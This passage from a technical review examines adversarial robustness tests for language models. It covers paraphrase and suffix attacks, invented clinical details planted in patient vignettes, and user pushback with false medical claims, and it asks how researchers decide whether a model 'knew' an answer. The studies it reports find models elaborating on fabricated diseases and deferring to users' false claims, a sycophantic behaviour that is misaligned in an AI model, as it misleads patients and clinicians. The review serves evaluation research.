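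Sharma and colleagues' published examples suggest that some rewordings are accepted even though they change the question. One document describes the 2017 earthquake in Pohang, South Korea, which experts first blamed on one fault and later on others. The original question asked for the "initial suspected cause", and the rewording asks for the "leading theory". The model replied that it couldn't answer from the passage, which is defensible because the passage describes a disagreement. In another example, a question about the total number of shares became one about the "total number per share". A third question asked for the best description of a disease in Tasmanian devils, and its rewording asks for the biological classification of an organism that spreads by contact and causes tumours.

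Other examples in the same set look like real failures. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite correctly answered a question about what would happen after farmers got rid of the local hawks. When the question was reworded with the same facts, the model said it couldn't answer, although the passage gave the answer.

### Earlier audits

Researchers who attacked text classifiers ran into this problem years earlier. Their attacks typically replaced words in a film review until a model misjudged its sentiment, and they assumed that the replacements kept the meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the meaning was preserved, and set 4 ("agree") as the minimum acceptable score. Two leading attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, averaged 3.28 and 2.70. In one case, TextFooler changed a "riveting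 and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" and counted the model's change from positive to negative as an error.

They also criticised earlier studies for asking people only how similar two texts were. People may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, even if those words reverse the meaning. A badly worded survey can therefore have the same weakness as the embedding measure.

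Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler. They raised the required similarity between sentences to 0.98 and between each word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, and added a grammar check. The average rating rose to about 4. The attack's success rate fell from 93 to 5 percent on Yelp reviews, and by at least 71 percentage points on all five datasets. Strict limits also exclude some good rewordings, so not all of the lost successes were invalid, but much of the original rate evidently depended on loose limits.

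Loose limits had also distorted the comparison between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but when Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, GeneticAttack's search did slightly better.

Later audits traced changes in meaning to how attacks choose replacement words. Some attacks use a language model to suggest words that fit the gap, but "good" and "bad" often fit the same gap. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) found that people generally judged that such replacements did not keep the meaning, whether or not they saw the surrounding sentence. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found many invalid replacements in four widely used methods. For instance, methods that take synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary-like database,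 ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses.

The most quoted figure comes from *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark built from 14 kinds of attack. The paper concluded that around 90 percent of the examples from most attack algorithms either changed the meaning or misled people too. Its own account of the filtering doesn't support so high a figure. Automatic filters removed 60 to 80 percent of the examples for failing to fool other models or for changing too many words, and neither fault shows that the meaning changed. Five people then labelled each remaining example. They agreed on a different label from the original for 20 to 30 percent of these, which had clearly changed in meaning, and failed to reach a four-vote agreement on another 30 to 40 percent, which were ambiguous.

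The largest of these audits, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), found a similar but milder problem. It surveyed 378 people about texts from nine attacks. Participants gave the original sentiment label to 72 percent of the altered texts, but to only 89 percent of the unaltered ones. The attacks therefore account for about 17 points of the disagreement, and the rest is ordinary disagreement about reviews. For two of the attacks, people recovered the original label only 55 percent of the time, little better than guessing, while for four others the difference from unaltered texts was not statistically significant. The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether people recovered the label, so limiting the number of edits, as Yao and colleagues did, is a poor way to preserve meaning.

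### Added tokens and imperfect wording

One of the attacks that Sharma and colleagues tested appends up to three tokens to the question and leaves the rest unchanged. They count the result as equivalent to the original because the suffix adds no task, assumption or information. This attack had the highest success rate on most of the open models they tested, reaching 82 percent for Llama-3.2-3B on one dataset, compared with 59 percent for their version of SECA.

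A limit on length doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same. Adding "+ 4" to "What is p if 24 = 2p" changes the answer from 12 to 10. Sharma and colleagues' argument has to hold for each suffix, and it is most plausible when the suffix is a stray character. In one of their examples, the attack added the letter "A" to the question about the Pohang earthquake. Llama-3.2-1B treated it as the start of a multiple-choice list, wrote the remaining options itself and picked a wrong one. In another, the ending "(a" led a model to choose "(c) None of the above" from a list that wasn't in the prompt.

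A person would probably ignore the stray letter, so the question still asks the same thing. But the suffix suggests a different format, and the model follows it. This is a real weakness that might matter to a user who pastes in an unfinished list. It is different from failing to understand a paraphrase, so the two failures should have separate rates. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the suffix attack is not strictly comparable with the others.

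The stray letter raises a broader objection to strict equivalence. Competent readers cope with imperfect questions, and a useful model should too. In an example from Liang and colleagues, SECA reworded "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" over several rounds, and one of the later versions was "Which historical plant is acknowledged as the ancestor of modern maize?" This version drops "wild" and adds "historical", so a strict judge could reject it. But anyone who knows that maize descends from a wild grass called teosinte would give that answer to both questions, and so should a model that knows it.

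Dyrmishi and colleagues' results support this objection. Participants gave TextFooler's altered texts an average score of only 2.47 out of 4 for keeping the original meaning. Yet people who saw only the altered texts from this attack gave the original label 86 percent of the time, almost as often as for unaltered texts. To find out whether the answer key still applies, it may be better to have people answer the reworded question without seeing the original than to ask them whether the two are equivalent.

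Sentiment is easier to preserve than the meaning of a question, however. A review can lose much of its detail and still be clearly positive, but a question about an equation may depend on a single digit. Readers can also correct a question only if they notice the error. Someone with the company's accounts would probably guess what "total number per share" was supposed to mean. But nothing about "leading theory" suggests that the writer meant the first theory, so a careful reader would answer the question as written. Rewordings that change the meaning are therefore harder to excuse when they are fluent than when they are clumsy, and language models are good at writing fluently.

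## Prompts that assert something false

Some attacks keep the question and add a false claim to it. A user might describe a patient with a disease that doesn't exist, or insist that a correct answer is wrong. Checking for semantic equivalence doesn't help, because the attacker changes the prompt's meaning on purpose. The test's validity depends on whether the claim is false and whether the correct answer is still correct after the claim is added.

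Even if both hold, a bad reply has three possible explanations. The model may be unable to detect that the claim is false (ignorance), or it may detect this but go along with the user (deference). It may also treat the claim as a stipulation, something to assume for the exercise, as a student does when an exam question describes an unlikely patient.

### Invented details in clinical cases

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, gave six language models 300 simulated patient cases that physicians had validated. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. A reply counted as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail. The preprint, *Large Language Models Are Highly Vulnerable to Adversarial Hallucination Attacks* (2025), adds that the cases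 came in short and long versions with the same medical content, and that the short ones had slightly higher odds of producing a hallucination.

Each model was given the vignettes under ordinary settings, with a cautionary prompt, and at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its choice of words. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the caution as a one-line reminder that the information might be inaccurate. The experiment produced 5,400 replies, or one per vignette, model and condition.

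Under ordinary settings, the average hallucination rate was 66 percent. GPT-4o did best, at 53 percent. A distilled version of DeepSeek (a smaller model trained on DeepSeek's outputs) did worst, and Medical Economics (2025) reports a highest rate of 83 percent. The caution lowered the average to 44 percent and GPT-4o's rate to 23 percent. Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference.

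Nobody searched for details that would fool a particular model, and each model was run only once per vignette in each condition, so these rates are free of the best-of-K inflation that complicates SECA's. The errors also persisted at temperature 0, which counts against random slips as an explanation. At that setting a model always takes its most probable next token, so occasional errors should mostly disappear.

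The definition of failure is broad, though. HealthDay quotes a chatbot that called the invented Casper-Lew Syndrome "a rare neurological condition" and listed its symptoms, which is plainly a factuality error. A model that repeated an invented blood result and suggested rerunning the test would also fail by elaborating on it, but that reply would do much less harm.

The same group later tested GPT-5 and reported in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) that it adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65 percent of runs, more often than GPT-4o had. A single mitigation prompt cut this to just under 8 percent.

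Allaf and Ozcan (2026) ran a retest with a different design, published in September as *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*. They put 100 orthodontic questions to five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Forty-five of the questions mentioned something invented, such as a bracket system or a measurement index. In replies to these questions, 27 percent of answers could alter treatment, compared with 2 percent for the rest. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because an answer could count as describing a fabricated protocol only if the question contained something invented. The rate was similar whether the invented item was the subject of the question (29 percent) or a passing detail (25 percent).

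Allaf and Ozcan's 27 percent isn't comparable with the 66 percent in the vignette study, because they counted only errors that could change what a clinician does. Their hedging figures are closer to what the vignette study measured. Of the 225 replies to questions with an invented element, 175 contained no expression of doubt. Claude Opus 4.5 hedged in 42 percent of its replies and Llama 3.3 in 9 percent. Allaf and Ozcan identified hedges using a list of 36 phrases, so a flat statement that the product doesn't exist could have counted as unhedged. Newer releases have since replaced most of these models, as well as GPT-5, so the results are a better guide to the problem than to current rates.

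### Separating ignorance, deference and stipulation

Textbooks don't list nonexistent diseases, so a model has to infer that Casper-Lew Syndrome isn't real from the name's absence from its training data. This is difficult because the names of thousands of real diseases rarely appear in that data.

The obvious control is to ask about the detail alone, with a question such as "Is Casper-Lew Syndrome a recognised disease?" If the model answers yes, missing knowledge is enough to explain why it went along with the vignette. If it answers no, the tester should check that it answers yes for real but rare diseases, since a model that rejects every unfamiliar name does not distinguish real diseases from invented ones. "What causes Casper-Lew Syndrome?" would not work as a control because it presupposes that the disease exists, which repeats the attack in a shorter form. *Can LLMs Ground when they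 (Don't) Know* (2025) compares direct and loaded questions about political facts and records whether the model accepts or rejects the false presupposition.

Removing the invented syndrome from the prompts in the vignette study would show whether it changed the diagnosis or treatment, or was only mentioned. The failure that the study scored would then be almost impossible, because models would have no invented detail to elaborate on.

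A tester can also ask the model to point out anything in the vignette that it doesn't recognise. If it picks out the invented term and not the real ones, it was able to spot the term all along. The test still doesn't distinguish deference from stipulation, because the request implies both that the user would welcome a correction and that the details are open to question. To separate them, the tester could say that the patient is real and that the notes need to be accurate, without asking for corrections. That makes it unreasonable to assume the details for the sake of argument, but does less to relieve any pressure to agree.

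The table sets out what each explanation predicts for a vignette that mentions Casper-Lew Syndrome. Real models will mix these patterns.

| Explanation | Asked whether the syndrome exists | Told that the patient is real | Invited to correct the vignette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Can't tell it from a rare real disease | Still elaborates | Still elaborates, or doubts real details too |
| Deference | Says that it doesn't exist | Mostly still elaborates | Flags it |
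| Stipulation | Says that it doesn't exist | Flags it | Flags it |

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) comes close to ruling out ignorance as the reason its models went along with false premises. The study used drugs whose brand and generic names the models could match almost perfectly. Its requests treated the two names as different drugs, much like asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests and Llama3-8B with 47. It would also be unnatural to read such requests as asking the model to suppose that the drugs differ, since a user who asks which painkiller is safer wants to know about actual painkillers.

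When Chen and colleagues told the models that they could refuse, GPT-4o rejected 31 of the 50 requests. When they also prompted it to recall the facts about the drugs, it rejected 47 and correctly explained why. Permission to refuse accounts for most of the improvement, which is consistent with deference. The rest suggests something between ignorance and deference, where the model has the fact but doesn't use it without a cue in the prompt.

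In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran the removal control on a large scale. They gave 11 model configurations 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions, first unaltered and then with one false claim supporting a wrong option. With the claim added, the models gave wrong answers to 51.5 percent of the questions they had first answered correctly. With extra reasoning turned on, the rate was 36 percent for GPT-5.4 and 65 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Gemini had scored slightly higher on the original questions. Most of the wrong answers were the option that the false claim supported, so the claim usually steered the models toward that option instead of just confusing them.

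In a second version, the prompt contained a false claim for every wrong option and a true one for the correct option. Only 19 percent of the originally correct answers changed. A model can't accept all of these contradictory claims, so it has to judge between them, and the lower rate suggests that many of the earlier errors came from accepting the only claim in the prompt. However, the true claim also supplies information, which weakens this evidence. On the set of expert-level questions, accuracy rose from 49 percent without any claims to 56 percent with all of them.

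Clinical reviewers agreed that the original answer was still correct in 84 percent of the items they checked. If that sample is typical, the doubtful items could account for at most about a third of the changed answers, even if the model changed its answer on every one. The results are harder to interpret for claims attributed to an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note, which were the most damaging and succeeded 70 percent of the time. Guidelines change, and a model can't rule out a revision made after its training. Accepting such a claim may show poor judgement about the source without showing that the model's grasp of the medicine was weak.

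### When the user argues

A false detail planted in a prompt usually passes without comment, but a user who argues for a false claim makes the disagreement obvious. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) describes an experiment, published in *Scientific Reports*, that examined how easily seven models reaffirmed misinformation, how easily argument persuaded them, and whether they could correct themselves.

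Of seven models, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm false statements that were repeated in a conversation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. The others were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-R1. All seven were more susceptible on obscure topics. The university takes this to imply that more training data on a topic makes a model more resistant. This is plausible and suggests that ignorance is part of the cause, though obscure topics can differ from familiar ones in other ways.

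The other results are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable model when the prompts grew more argumentative, but mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers couldn't reliably interpret the sarcasm. Its ranking may therefore reflect the scoring more than persuasion. Four models corrected all their errors when they had a second opportunity. This doesn't prove that they knew the answers if the choice was simply between accepting and rejecting a statement, because any model that changed its mind would then be right the second time. Some models also swung back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, which steady deference wouldn't produce. The senior author, the cardiologist Marvin Slepian, calls this pattern "reverberation". Most of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and among the sixty models compared in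 *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), more capable ones tended to give in less.

A much larger experiment better tests whether models accept false claims out of ignorance, because it sometimes gave them the right answer. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials with five open models and 500 medical questions. The user made the false claim either in the first message or as a challenge after the model had answered correctly. In half the trials, the verified answer was in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts.

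| When the user makes the false claim | Gives in without the verified answer | Gives in with it |
|---|---|---|
| In the first message | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| After a correct answer | 7.8% | 6.3% |

Supplying the answer removed nearly two thirds of the failures when the false claim was in the first message, but only about a fifth of those that followed a challenge. Ignorance therefore seems to matter more when the user opens with the false claim, while deference seems to matter more when the user pushes back. The raw rates probably exaggerate the difference, because the second row includes only questions the model first got right, and supplying the answer adds harder questions to that group. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, Ping and colleagues found that withholding the answer multiplied the odds of giving in by 4.9 for claims in the first message and by 2.3 for later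 challenges.

The odds of a model giving in also varied with the user's claimed expertise. In the later challenges, they were 2.6 times as high for a self-described physician as for a layperson, 2.2 times as high for a medical student, and only 1.2 times as high for a nurse. The physician result might reflect sensible deference to someone who knows more, but deferring more to a medical student than to a nurse makes little sense if the models were weighing expertise.

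These rates are far below the 51.5 percent in *MedMisBench*, even though both experiments presented models with false medical claims. The experiments used different models and different tasks. Ping and colleagues scored written answers to health questions from US government websites, while Zhou and colleagues used exam questions and aimed each claim at one of the answer options. Neither experiment measures how often language models accept falsehoods in general.

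A false argument can also persuade a model when it doesn't come from a user. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) presented the same counterarguments both as a user's rebuttal and as one side of a dispute for the model to judge. GPT-4.1 adopted the counterargument 36 percent of the time when it was a rebuttal and 27 percent when the model was a neutral judge. The difference of about 10 points is a reasonable estimate of the effect of the conversational framing. Most of the effect remained without that framing, so deference to the user does not account for the whole 36 percent.

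Tests that pressure a model repeatedly need a separate control for the repetition itself. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), the model first answers with no hint of the user's opinion, and the user then pushes a wrong answer three times in fixed wording. Some versions add an appeal to authority or an emotional remark before that wording, while one only repeats the push. Comparing the versions shows how much the appeal or remark adds to the effect of repetition.

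### What a cautionary prompt shows

The caution in the vignette study said that something might be wrong, but it didn't say what and supplied no medical facts. If a warned model questions the invented syndrome and leaves the real findings alone, it must have known enough to recognise the problem, so ignorance can't fully explain its earlier reply. GPT-5's drop from 65 to under 8 percent looks like strong evidence of this.

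But every vignette contained an invented detail, so a model could also have scored very well by doubting every unfamiliar term. There were no comparison vignettes with rare but real details in the same places. If a warned model flags 90 percent of invented terms and 10 percent of real but unfamiliar ones, and 2 percent of the unfamiliar terms in hospital notes are mistakes, only about 16 percent of its flags would be right. Doctors would soon learn to ignore them.

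Chen and colleagues found that the combined prompt took Llama3-8B from complying with almost every request to refusing two thirds of them without giving the correct reason. They also trained two models on examples of illogical requests paired with the right refusals. GPT-4o-mini then rejected all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs, up from 12, and gave the correct reason for 79. But it complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests, and Llama3-8B with only 12. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training did not cause over-rejection, partly because the models explained their refusals, but that is a generous reading of these results.

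Reminders can also help when no invented detail is involved. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports on an experiment in which brief safety reminders cut potentially harmful choices from 16.6 to 10.1 percent across 20 models. Such reminders may work by making a model more careful in general, so a model that does better after a warning hasn't necessarily recognised the particular falsehood.

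A warning doesn't separate deference from stipulation either, because it both permits the model to disagree and signals that the details of the case aren't to be taken as given. The remaining failures, which average 44 percent after the caution, are just as ambiguous. They could include terms the models couldn't recognise and others they would have questioned after a stronger or more specific instruction.

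### Whether this is a robustness weakness

One argument for calling the acceptance of false premises a weakness is that ordinary users get things wrong in good faith. A patient may not know that acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug, and a tired doctor may mistype the name of a test. *CREPE* (2022) built a benchmark from questions with false presuppositions, asked by people who wanted information. It follows an older argument from linguistics that such a question has no direct answer, so the right reply is to deny the presupposition. By that standard, a chatbot that describes the symptoms of the invented Casper-Lew Syndrome has failed, even if it would have said the disease does not exist when asked directly.

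Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, found that reasoning models were slightly more accurate than other models but still failed to challenge between 26 and 42 percent of false presuppositions. The consequences can be serious. Clinicians who reviewed cases from *MedMisBench* saw potential for serious harm in 38 percent of them.

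On the other hand, a doctor who reads a colleague's referral letter doesn't check that every test in it exists, and an assistant that questioned every unfamiliar term would be tiresome and sometimes wrong, especially about drugs approved after its training. A scoping review, *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, classes the vignette study as not mimicking the real world, because it deliberately misrepresents facts. Allaf and Ozcan describe their questions as a stress test and warn against reading the results as rates in ordinary use. How strong this objection is depends on the setting. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that nine models could also repeat false claims placed in realistic hospital notes and social-media discussions, where nothing marks the claim as part of a test.

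The two sides are partly talking about different things, robustness and medical knowledge. A system that elaborates on an invented disease for a real patient is unreliable in a way that matters, and it's fair to call that a lack of robustness. It is much weaker evidence that the model's medical knowledge is fragile. A model may recommend the right treatment for meningitis and still generate false claims about a syndrome that someone slipped into the notes. *MedMisBench* comes closer to testing for fragile knowledge because it counts correct medical answers that become wrong, although one correct answer to a multiple-choice question is weak evidence of knowledge.

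## Whether the model knew the answer

An attack can show that a model's knowledge is fragile only if the model knew the answer beforehand. Researchers can't observe this knowledge directly, so they infer it from correct answers the model gave before the attack. They differ widely in how many correct answers they require and what kind of question they use, and a lenient test can count correct guesses as knowledge.

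### Sorting errors by what the model knew

In their 2024 paper on ignorance and error, Simhi and colleagues label a hallucination HK+ if the model demonstrably holds the right answer and HK− if it doesn't.

They worked with three small open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) and two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. To test knowledge, they put each question after three worked examples and collected six answers, one by greedy decoding (equivalent to temperature 0) and five by sampling with some randomness. If all six contained the right answer, the question counted as known. If none did, the error counted as HK−. They set aside the questions in between, about 5 percent.

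They then asked the known questions again in a different setting, using greedy decoding, and counted each new error as HK+. Only the text around each question changed, so they didn't need an equivalence checker. The table gives the share of known questions that the models got wrong, from the lowest of the three models to the highest.

| Setting | Text before the question | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
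|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | An instruction to be accurate and factual | 4–5% | 8–12% |
| Persona | A plea for help in some character's voice, such as a nervous grandmother's | 4–6% | 9–13% |
| Alice-Bob | A story about two students taking a hard test, with spelling mistakes | 4–6% | 9–14% |
| Snowballing | Three other questions with wrong answers | 11–18% | 16–24% |

The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest. The pattern is still odd, because an instruction to be accurate led to almost as many wrong answers as a story about students barely passing a test. In the truthful setting, Llama changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

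One possible reason is that the first three settings, whatever their content, used only one worked example, while the knowledge test used three. When Simhi and colleagues varied the details of the knowledge test on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, its verdicts agreed 92 to 94 percent of the time on average, but only about 80 percent when they removed the worked examples. Some HK+ errors may therefore come from the missing examples. Asking the known questions again with one worked example and no added text could test this.

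Greedy decoding rules out random slips, but a question can still pass the knowledge test when the model is close to undecided. Suppose that under ordinary sampling a model would give the right answer 70 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 30 percent of the time. The test samples at temperature 0.5, which squares these probabilities and rescales them, so the right answer rises to 84 percent (treating each answer as a single token). The chance that all five samples are right is then 43 percent, and the greedy answer is always right, so nearly half of such questions would count as known, although a small push could switch the model to the wrong answer.

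The errors also differed a lot from model to model. Among questions that two models both knew, the overlap in their HK+ errors ranged from 0.1 to 0.36, where 1 means identical lists. This is some evidence against faulty answer keys as the main cause, since a faulty key would tend to get several models marked wrong on the same question.

### Errors made with certainty

If HK+ errors were all near-ties, they would be fairly harmless, because a user could ask several times and notice that the answers differed. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that a model makes with certainty on questions it has already shown it can answer. They kept the two question sets, the six-answer knowledge test and the three original models, and added versions trained to follow instructions and a larger Gemma model with 27 billion parameters.

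They measured certainty in three ways. The simplest is the probability of the first token of the answer. The next is the gap between that probability and the probability of the runner-up. The last, semantic entropy, requires sampling about ten answers and grouping them by meaning:

SE ≈ −(1/C) Σ log p(cᵢ | x)

Here x is the prompt, C is the number of groups, and p(cᵢ | x) is the probability of group i. The result is 0 if every answer means the same thing and 0.69 if there are two equally likely meanings, so low values indicate certainty.

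To decide what counts as certain, they chose the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes when it treats certain answers as right and uncertain ones as wrong:

T\* = the value of t that minimises (wrong answers with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t)

They set the threshold using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Right answers are far more common in practice, so the natural mix would have lowered the threshold and made more errors count as certain. Even so, 10 to 40 percent of the HK+ errors were above the stricter threshold, depending on the model, question set and measure.

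That range shows that certainty is an imperfect guide to correctness, but some of these answers were "certain" only in a loose sense. For Mistral-7B, the threshold was a first-token probability of about 0.5. The three base models' published examples of errors classed as certain have probabilities of 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49. The instruction-trained models come closer to the ordinary meaning of "certain". About a fifth of Mistral-Instruct's errors had a probability of 0.9 or higher.

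Errors made with certainty were also rare. In one of the two settings tested, Llama-3.1-8B gave 643 wrong answers and 17,180 right ones on TriviaQA. If 10 to 40 percent of the wrong answers were given with certainty, such errors occurred on 0.4 to 1.4 percent of the questions whose answers the model knew.

### Whether the same errors come back

Some errors in any collection will have higher probabilities than others, and a different handful might come out on top each time. To test for this kind of noise, Simhi and colleagues compared two settings. One was the Alice-Bob story. In the other, a child asks for help with a big school project. They listed the questions that produced certain errors in each setting and measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on either:

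J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

They then drew random subsets of the same sizes from all the HK+ errors in each setting, 10,000 times, and measured how much those subsets overlapped. For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, the certain errors overlapped by 27.42 percent and the random subsets by 3.55 percent. If each list held 120 questions, about 52 would be shared instead of 8. The certain errors overlapped more than the random subsets for every model, question set and measure, but the difference was sometimes small. With semantic entropy, the overlaps for Llama on Natural Questions were 7.14 and 3.03 percent.

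So certainty isn't randomly distributed among errors. Simhi and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that high-certainty errors are a distinct phenomenon. But they also measured the overlap for the *least* certain errors, and for Llama on TriviaQA it was 17.91 percent, again far above the random figure. It seems that a question which produces an unusually certain or uncertain error in one setting tends to produce the same kind in the other. High-certainty errors recurred more than the least certain ones in all 12 combinations of model and question set. The gap was small for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions (34.53 against 28.93 percent) and larger for Mistral-Instruct on TriviaQA (36.48 against 14.41 percent).

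Errors can also recur because the answer key is wrong or incomplete. One of the six published examples is a question about the measure of the number of different species in an area. Gemma answered "species richness", which is the standard term, but this counted as a hallucination because the key has "biodiversity". Another is about who played the mother on *Lost in Space*. The key has June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, and the instruction-trained Gemma named Molly Parker, who played the part in the 2018 remake. A model could have good reason to be certain of either answer and repeat it in any setting, so errors like these would easily pass the test against noise.

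Simhi and colleagues had already removed between 10 and 45 percent of the scored errors as possible marking mistakes. But their filters were designed to catch answers worded much like the key, or synonyms of it, and would miss a question with two right answers. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but two doubtful ones among them make the recurrence test weaker evidence of overridden knowledge than it first appears.

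### Permission to guess

The Alice-Bob story raises a different problem because it gives the model reasons to answer badly. In the story, Alice is the smarter student and the model plays Bob. Both students only need to pass, half marks are enough, and guessing is better than leaving a blank. A wrong answer might then be a reasonable portrayal of Bob. Going along with a story in this way resembles going along with a user's false premise.

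The child's request contains none of this; the child wants to do a really good job and asks for help with the tricky parts. Most of the errors persisted without permission to guess, which suggests that it was not their main cause. Llama made 643 errors on TriviaQA in the child's setting and 687 in the Alice-Bob setting. The child's setting had the lower error rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, but the largest reduction was about a third, for the instruction-trained Gemma on Natural Questions.

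Permission to guess may therefore explain some of the errors, especially in instruction-trained models, but it can't explain most of them. The two settings are less independent than the recurrence test ideally requires. Simhi and colleagues deliberately wrote the child's request as another student scenario, without the spelling mistakes. Both settings also describe the material as hard and use a single worked example.

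### Knowledge and certainty together

In *HACK* (October 2025), Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues addressed part of this problem by writing a wider range of prompts, 56 in all, meant to sound like ordinary use. They ranged from "Please help me with the next questions!" to a formal instruction to rely on verifiable facts and not speculate. With ten of these prompts, the three base models got between 4 and 5 percent of known TriviaQA questions wrong, and between 7 and 11 percent of known Natural Questions. The Alice-Bob rates were only slightly higher. By this comparison, the story's peculiarities, including its spelling mistakes, account for at most about a quarter of the errors made with it.

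The ordinary prompts aren't perfectly neutral either. Two of them call the question "tricky", which could push a model away from the obvious answer. The full set also includes the child's request and the Alice-Bob story itself.

*HACK* sorts hallucinations by both knowledge and certainty, which gives four kinds.

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Model holds the answer (HK+) | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
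| Model lacks the answer (HK−) | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Errors the models made with certainty accounted for between 9 and 43 percent of HK+ errors on average across the prompts. They recurred from one prompt setting to another more often than expected by chance. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure will avoid many of its hesitant errors but will still make these. Methods of that kind did well on hallucinations in general and much worse on errors made with certainty.

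The most useful addition in *HACK* is a check on the knowledge labels that doesn't rely on asking more questions. The researchers compared the model's internal states after right answers and after hallucinations, then used the difference to adjust its states while it answered:

E′ = E + α(F − H)

F and H are the average states for correct answers and hallucinations, E is the state for the current question, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. The adjustment contains no information about the question, so the reasoning is that if it corrects an answer, the model must already have had the fact.

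The adjustment corrected between 7 and 23 percent of HK+ errors, but only between 2 and 7 percent of HK− errors. The labels evidently track a real difference, but it might be smaller than the difference between knowing the answer and not knowing it. A model that nearly gave the right answer needs only a small push, and perhaps any of many directions would work. Testing random directions would help settle this. The adjustment also left most HK+ errors uncorrected, so an uncorrected error doesn't show that the model lacked the fact.

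HK− is the less certain of the two labels because, as Simhi and colleagues acknowledge, a model may hold a fact internally and still never produce it, however often someone asks. A tester can be sure that the model doesn't know the answer only by asking a question it has no way to answer. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) do this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* by asking about invented entities and about values withheld from a document. For real but obscure facts, they expect the model to have trouble finding the answer but don't assume that it doesn't know it.

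### When the right option need only be the most probable

SECA's knowledge test was much weaker than the one Simhi and colleagues used, which required six right answers out of six. Liang and colleagues required only that the correct option be the most probable. With four options, a model could pass by giving the correct one a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, even though it would then choose wrongly more often than correctly. The same model would have only about a 4 percent chance of passing Simhi and colleagues' test.

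Liang and colleagues applied their condition to all seven target models at once, and seven models are unlikely to all guess the same question correctly. But this mainly protects against questions that none of them can answer. A weak model can still guess correctly on a question that the stronger ones know. Suppose the other six models know the answers to 100 questions, and the weakest knows 40 of them and guesses on the other 60. It will guess about 15 correctly, so 15 of the 55 questions that survive the filter, or 27 percent, will be ones it didn't know.

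An attack on those 15 can't expose fragile knowledge, however natural the rewording. The filter probably lets through both shaky and lucky answers, given how often Llama-3.2-3B failed on the unaltered questions. If a model always gave its most probable letter, the filter would remove every question the model gets wrong, but the attack samples answers with randomness.

Many of SECA's questions require reasoning, whereas HK+ and HK− were designed for stored facts. A model presumably hasn't memorised the solution to 24 = 2p the way it has memorised the capital of France. Knowing the answer to such a question means being able to work it out, so a better test would be whether the model can also solve 36 = 3q and a dozen other equations of the same kind.

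### Recognising, recalling and holding a fact

Answering a multiple-choice question and producing an answer unaided are different tasks. A four-option question includes the correct answer, so a model may recognise an answer it couldn't have recalled. It may also recall the answer but pick the wrong letter because it handles the format badly. Or it may have learned a fact that it can neither recall nor recognise because of how the question is worded.

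Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested separately whether models had stored a fact and whether they could recall it, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears and had it continue, or replaced the last sentence with a direct question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, using two wordings to ask for the item that comes later in the source text and two to ask for the item that comes first. They also made multiple-choice versions in which the correct option appeared equally often under each letter. The models answered every prompt eight times.

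If g(q) is the share of right answers to question q, leaving out the few that the grader couldn't clearly mark right or wrong, the two standards are:

- The model has stored the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two tasks based on the passage.
- The model knows the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four recall questions.

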